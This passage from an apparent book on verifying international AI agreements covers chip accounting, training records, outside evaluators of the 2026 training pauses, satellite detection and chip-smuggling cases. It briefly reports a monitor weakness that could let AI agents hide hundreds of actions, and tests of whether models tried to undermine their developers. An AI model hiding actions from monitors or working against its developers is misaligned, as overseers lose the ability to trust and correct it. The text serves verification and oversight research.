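Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors must confirm: that declared models and their outputs came from where the developer says, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The next chapter covers the last claim.

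They describe six layers of evidence for these claims:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Ideally each of the six layers could detect a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. For now, governments would have to rely mostly on people. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a developer could probably get round the chip-based methods until researchers have done much more work. Training a frontier model in secret takes many people, any of whom might talk, whereas one person can copy a file.

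The same report treats a halt as a rule that inspectors could check. A developer that kept training a model after promising to stop would create a new, more capable version with a suspicious history, and one that kept deploying the model widely would create new output. But the methods apply mainly to work on thousands of chips over several months, and may not catch a developer that runs the model for a few users.

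Harack, Trager and colleagues' summary of *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers five families of possible international agreements. It describes an ideal scheme as one that shows a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Iraq had no such scheme, because the evidence about its weapons could also have helped someone attack Saddam. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

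Some newer work addresses narrower claims. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with an operator who wants to prove that a particular group of chips ran no undeclared jobs. It does not cover chips elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would record what the chips do. A chip can do only so much work in a day, so if permitted jobs account for all of it, the chip had no time for a forbidden one.

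*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that takes an engineer's training job, trains the model and issues a signed record of the data, settings and result. An outsider can check the signature and compare fingerprints. So far the prototype handles only fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images or making predictions from tables.

| Method | What it could prove | What the developer must disclose | Status |
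|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed deletion | One copy of the weights is gone | The file and its fingerprint | Possible now |
| Encryption from the start | Every copy is unreadable without the keys | How it controls the keys and chips | Proposed |
| Shavit's records | Monitored chips did no large forbidden training | Chips, fingerprints and transcripts, with the contents protected | Proposed |
| Signed training records | A model came from the stated data and settings | The record and any files to be compared | Prototype for small tasks |
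| Fingerprinting a group of chips | Those chips ran no undeclared jobs | Fingerprints of what goes in and out | Research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A violation, if somebody reveals it | Access to staff | Possible now |

### Why the records have to come first

None of the methods based on records can cover the period before the records began. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* makes this point about deletion. Methods that rely on proofs made during training require the developer to have planned for verification and kept the right material, so they are much less useful when a request arrives after training has finished.

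Suppose a company trains a dangerous model in 2026, signs an agreement in 2027 and starts logging every chip's activity the next day. In 2028, complete and accurate logs show that it has trained nothing forbidden since the agreement. But the 2026 weights could still be on a drive in someone's desk, and logs of later training would not reveal them.

A company could write a history of its earlier work, but by then it would know what inspectors wanted to hear. Inspectors trust a fingerprint recorded during training because the company could not easily change it later.

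Ordinary business records would help somewhat, as South Africa's electricity figures and shutdown logs did. An AI developer's computing invoices, job schedules and internal messages might show which models it had trained, but they would be much less useful for showing how many copies of those models its staff had made.

A developer that may want to prove something in 2030 could therefore start now by giving digital fingerprints of its training records to an outsider. The outsider would learn nothing about the contents unless the developer later chose to produce the originals.

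### What could outsiders confirm about the pauses of 2026?

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced pauses in some of their work in August and September 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause. Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company was claiming that some training had not taken place, though neither was giving up a capability permanently.

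The public could not verify the training pauses. Models usually come out some time after they are trained, so release dates are little help in detecting a two-week gap. Electricity use would not be conclusive either, because the same data centres also serve customers and run experiments. The pauses covered only some kinds of training, so an outsider would also have needed a list of every job and its purpose.

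Companies have reasons not to publish such a list. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show more to outside evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-level" access.

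The resulting agreements with METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which all test AI models for dangerous behaviour, differ a good deal. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and, for Apollo, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

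| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or period** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Selected models, data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
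| **Publication** | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions | Redactions allowed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions allowed; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's team at Anthropic is best placed to check a past pause, because it could ask to see the training logs. But it got this access in October, after the pause Anthropic announced in August. Unless Anthropic had given someone else fingerprints of its logs beforehand, METR would have to trust that nobody had changed the logs.

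Transluce will find it harder to tell the public anything about a pause at OpenAI, because pauses mostly concern models still in training and it may not publish results on unreleased models. It can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

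Apollo has agreed to test the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UNMOVIC had a similar difficulty interviewing Iraqi scientists, many of whom wanted an official in the room.

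An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows how much depends on such terms. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks from 21 July examining the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public only a broad summary. The company later said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems. The evaluators said they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word for them, just as they have only Iraq's word for its unilateral destruction of weapons.

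Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the November agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, said they did not look independent at all. That is too harsh on Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI for the work and has editorial control over its report. But critics are right that OpenAI decides on much of the access. OpenAI had also dismissed three employees before the assessments began, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dismissals may make other staff less willing to talk.

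None of this is a reason to think that either company lied about its pauses. Many employees would have known if training had continued, and a leak would have embarrassed the company. That is a sensible reason to believe the announcements, but it is much weaker than verification, and weaker still in a country where employees can't safely speak to outsiders.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

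Most of the burden of proof should fall on the developer. As Iraq did, it has most of the information, since it knows what it trained, where it stored the weights and who could copy them. Outsiders who had to prove that a secret copy existed would almost always fail. The developer can also keep records as it works, which is far easier than reconstructing them later.

Shavit compares the duty to cooperate with a financial audit, in which refusing to comply would itself indicate guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal a procedural violation. Governments could then punish a developer for turning inspectors away without having to claim that it still had the forbidden model. With Iraq, governments treated breaches of the rules as signs of hidden weapons.

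But Iraq's objection still applies, because some honest parties can't produce the proof. A company may have deleted old logs to save space, or bought a rival whose engineers have since left. A government may have to vouch for companies it barely supervised, much as Syria's new leaders had to answer for Assad's weapons.

How much a gap in a developer's records counts against it should depend on when the work took place. Once an agreement specifies which records to keep, an honest developer has little excuse for a large gap. In one version of Shavit's design, a chip can't resume work until a trusted server confirms receiving the fingerprint, so a developer could hardly lose it by accident. For earlier work, both honest and dishonest developers would have gaps. A developer should have to hand over the records it has and make its staff available, but a missing record should not be enough to find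 it in violation.

This would let some cheats keep old weights, which is a serious drawback. But if the rules demanded complete proof about the past, honest developers would fail along with the cheats, and inspectors would be no better at finding hidden copies.

The agreement should say in advance how much evidence is enough. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training jobs a year and accidentally loses one record in every thousand. It can expect about ten missing records a year, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. If any omission counted as a breach, almost every honest company of that size would be in breach. The agreement could instead allow up to 20 missing records, provided that the missing jobs together used too little computing to train a forbidden model. An honest company would exceed 20 less than once in 500 years, and the computing limit would prevent a dishonest one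 from using the allowance to hide a large run.

Shavit's formula offers another kind of standard, such as a 90 per cent chance of detecting a training run above a certain size within a month. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI. Governments would still have to decide what risk they could accept. If they decided only after an inspection, they could always ask for more evidence.

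A developer that finds an old copy of a model should be better off reporting it than hiding it. Iraq, by contrast, had an incentive to hide what it had not declared. The penalty could be much lower for anyone who corrects a past declaration, and lowest when the correction reveals something inspectors did not already know.

A permanent amnesty would invite abuse, because a cheat could use a hidden model for years and confess when inspectors came close. The reduction in penalty should therefore be smaller for later confessions, and it should not cover harm done with the model. Even a good rule will have less effect on executives who fear prosecution at home or lawsuits from customers, unless the authorities in their country agree to respect it.

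A developer also needs to know what it will gain by complying. Shavit and Baker et al. both discuss how verification might allow the United States to relax its controls on chip exports. A country that could show what it used the chips for might be able to buy more. This would give it a real incentive to comply, provided it believed that the United States would relax the controls.

One permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place whatever inspectors reported. Under an AI agreement, a restriction could instead end when inspectors report that the developer has met the standard, unless a large majority votes to keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a similar rule for challenge inspections. Exporters would also want protection, since they could not easily take chips back from a buyer that started cheating. They could deliver the chips in stages,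 with each shipment depending on the latest inspection.

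## Could a verified AI declaration still hide a dangerous capability?

Yes. In Syria, inspectors confirmed nearly everything on the government's list and still missed the bombs the government had left off. A country could likewise declare forty data centres, let inspectors check every chip in them, and run a forty-first in secret. The training records described in the last chapter would not expose it, because they cover only the chips inspectors know about. Inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips, starting with the number of chips factories had made.

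### A material balance for chips

Chips suit a material balance better than anthrax does, because nobody can make them in a converted vaccine plant. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three make the fast memory they need. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. Inspectors could therefore take the starting figure from suppliers, as they did for Iraq's imported missiles:

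unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (exported + destroyed + found in declared data centres)

Suppose a country has received a million chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a unit of computing power. Inspectors find 990,000. The missing 10,000 might be in a secret data centre. But if 1 per cent of chips break down each year and their owners throw them away, an honest country would have the same gap after a year.

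A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, tries to prevent that ambiguity. In Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), broken chips count as working until the treaty's officials arrange to certify their destruction. Countries may not destroy chips without oversight, and must give 14 days' notice before moving any. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.

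Today's accounts leave more than 1 per cent of chips untraced. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips, or 5 per cent, untraced. Inspectors who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Governments that could demand sales records should do much better.

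### What 10,000 missing chips could do

An H100-class chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released in 2025. The missing chips could therefore perform as many operations as GPT-4's training in about two months, but would need more than three and a half years to match Grok 3's.

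Whether that would break an agreement depends on its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a strict limit on the operations in one training run:

| Limit | Proposed in | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | One other proposal | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | Two other proposals | 8 years |

The calculation is an upper bound on what the missing chips could do. It assumes they all work, a fast network connects them, and somebody has the electricity, data and engineers to use them. Ten thousand chips lost by hundreds of separate owners would be much less of a threat. A model trained with as many operations as GPT-4 is also not alarming in itself, since the public has had access to much better models for years.

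But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If we assume that the number needed halves every year, then in about four years the 10,000 chips could train a model as good as Grok 3 in 90 days. A gap that inspectors could reasonably ignore today might therefore become serious even if the country acquired no more chips.

Running a stolen or secretly kept model takes far less computing power than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a trillion weights at one byte each. A cheat could therefore run a very large model on a cluster too small for MIRI's draft treaty to cover. A cheat with 10,000 chips could run up to about 770 copies, each handling many tasks at once.

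Some research needs even fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a finding that about half the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The paper describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. Researchers would still need many more chips to test their ideas at full scale, and a chip balance could help to catch them at that stage.

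### What satellites and electricity records can reveal

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the huge chillers that remove this heat make large sites easy to discover. Epoch AI identifies the cooling equipment in satellite images and uses it to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. For Google's data centre in Omaha, it also used regulatory filings, and estimated a power capacity of 237 megawatts (MW) and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s. It could only speculate about which part of Google was using the site. Outsiders can therefore estimate a site's computing capacity without being able to tell what it is used for.

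Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an outsider would see if the owner was not trying to hide anything:

| H100-class chips | Power | Visible signs | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very poor |

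A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 square metres of floor, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers beside it is therefore worth a visit from inspectors.

The best published test of satellite detection used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This evidence is thin because the sample was small and included no disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

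Electricity records are of limited use in finding a hidden data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Investigators would also need the power companies' help, which a cheating government could forbid. The government could keep surveillance aircraft out of its airspace too, but it couldn't stop satellites from passing overhead.

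A government that set out to hide a data centre could probably hide a bigger one. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A state could therefore power such a site off the grid. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre under the sea. They also suggest checking declared data centres for hidden rooms.

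### What the smuggling cases reveal

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the rules. Their record gives some idea of how well anyone can track chips today.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports pointed to almost 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25 per cent. It then discounted for unproven allegations and combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of resellers in China and how much they sold.

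Epoch AI's 25 per cent is one of the few published figures for how often anyone notices missing chips, but it is an educated guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It is also not an estimate of an inspector's chance of finding a secret data centre. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so many of them may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare under a future agreement.

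One of the cases is a small-scale chip balance. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 missing chips were mostly newer models, with the combined computing power of about 111,000 H100s. In 90 days they could do about three-quarters of the computation that went into Grok 3. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

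The case against three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, suggests that inspectors can be fooled even at a declared site. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors say the men arranged for a company in South-East Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that they allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors, with the maker's labels and boxes, while the real ones were already on their way. These are allegations, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

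If the allegations are true, an auditor who counted boxes confirmed only how many there were. Inspectors would need to switch the machines on and read the chips' identities electronically. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposes software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China. It also suggests requiring owners to notify the US government when they sell or transfer controlled chips abroad.

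Suppliers' delivery records identify only the first buyer. Faisal (2026) reviewed four US prosecutions in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* and found that in each case the first sale was legal, and resellers and shell companies diverted the chips later. A chip balance therefore has to follow each chip through every resale, which nobody had to do for the missiles that Iraq bought directly from their maker.

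### People who might talk

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them could report it. If each person who knows about the site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent when 200 people know and 18 per cent when only 20 do.

A cheat might try to avoid detection by satellites by spreading its chips over many small sites and linking them through the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would make leaks more likely, because technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and a government could not be sure that every technician would keep quiet.

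The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, and in a dictatorship they may not. Thousands of people worked on Iraq's weapons programmes, yet Iraq denied its biological programme for four years. A leak may also come too late to prevent the harm.

### Catching the use of a hidden model

Syria's undeclared bombs gave off no heat and drew no power, and inspectors did not find them until Assad had fallen. A large cluster of chips is much easier to notice while it is running. But once a violator has trained a model, it can copy the weights to another building and use the chips for ordinary work.

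Inspectors would have very little to find if a model's owner had overwritten the drive that held it. Live anthrax survived for years in the ground at Al Hakam, but an overwritten drive keeps no trace of the model.

Syria exposed its hidden sarin by using it, because chemists could match the samples to the government's stock. A government that used a secret model to find weaknesses in other countries' computers might leave no such distinctive evidence. Its victims might never notice the intrusion, and if they did, they could blame skilled human hackers or a model that the agreement allowed.

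In *AI 2040* (2026), a critic of a proposed US–Chinese agreement argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can. The danger from an AI project gives no signal that clear, and governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who often disagree. With sarin, governments could at least read the laboratory results, though Russia disputed the findings for years.

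### Could a hidden project catch up?

Harack and colleagues think governments could learn to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to develop AI jointly under mutual inspection. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay supporting the proposal, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records would lead to many of the others. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

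The estimate of 98.5 per cent comes from people who want the plan to succeed, although it allows for a government hiding as many chips as it can. Even if it is right, the remaining 1.5 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI counted would be about 300,000. In 90 days they could do about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, twice what it took to train Grok 3. The optimists' case therefore depends on the secret project falling behind because everyone else has about 65 times as many chips, rather than on the hidden chips being harmless.

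This works only while the open projects keep advancing. If the agreement halts them, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses this with an economic model of two rival countries. As a country's computing power grows during a pause, it could secretly reach the frontier in less time, leaving its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep to the pause for 18.9 months. If they also do matching safety research and verify it, the pause can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact numbers depend on the example, but they suggest that cheaper inspections can prolong a pause without making it permanent.

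Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about finding secret sites than about monitoring known ones or tracking new chips. As dangerous models become cheaper to train, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that this could eventually defeat the plan, because anybody could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

An essay in War on the Rocks gives a political reason for scepticism. Each additional check may reveal valuable secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand still more checks. The inspections in Iraq faced a similar conflict between access and security.

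Much of this disagreement depends on how many chips a dangerous project would need. With today's methods, governments have a good chance of finding a project that needs 100,000 chips, but they probably would not find one that needs 1,000 unless somebody talked. Nobody knows how many chips such a project would need, and the number will probably fall.

### How to report a clean result

After a successful inspection, inspectors could truthfully announce that they had verified all the declared chips. In 2014, officials left out the word "declared" and misled people about Syria. A number is harder to drop by accident, so inspectors should report their findings as a share of everything the country is known to have received. For the imaginary country with a million chips, they might write:

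- We checked all 40 data centres that the country declared.
- We found 990,000 of the one million chips that suppliers delivered.
- The other 10,000 could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. We do not know whether they still work.
- We searched satellite images of four-fifths of the country. We would probably have noticed a site above 10 MW, but not a smaller one.
- We asked to visit 12 other buildings, and the government let us into nine.

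The fourth line matters because how much finding nothing should reassure readers depends on how likely the search was to find a site. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden site, and a search would find a 10,000-chip site 80 per cent of the time but a 1,000-chip site only 5 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden site falls to about 5 per cent if the concern was a 10,000-chip site, but only to 19 per cent if it was a 1,000-chip site. A report containing only "no undeclared sites found" would encourage readers to feel equally safe in both cases.

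The third line guards against a false alarm like the one over Iraq. Inspectors should also say which innocent explanations they have tested and what evidence would settle the question.

Inspectors should also keep unresolved questions open. The OPCW never closed its questions about Syria's declaration, so it had a list to work from when a new government let its teams in. With AI, a gap of 1,000 chips that looks trivial one year may be enough to train a dangerous model a few years later. Each finding should therefore have a review date, and inspectors should reassess old gaps whenever training takes much less computing power. A country that has met the agreed standard should still get its reward on time, because otherwise the open questions would become a permanent punishment, as they did for Iraq.

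The search for undeclared sites needs its own staff and budget. Checking a declared data centre produces a result managers can count, while a year of searching may produce nothing. When money is short, managers will be tempted to cut the search first. Researchers already seem to favour the easier job. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight proposals for AI agreements gave more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. They caution that more research on detection might not achieve much, because progress on it may be harder.

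A separate search team could have the opposite problem if its funding depended on finding violations, since it might start to see violations that aren't there. Governments could instead test the team by leaving a few real data centres of different sizes off the list it receives, with the owners' consent, and counting how many it finds. They could then report a measured detection rate, at least for sites that nobody had tried very hard to hide.
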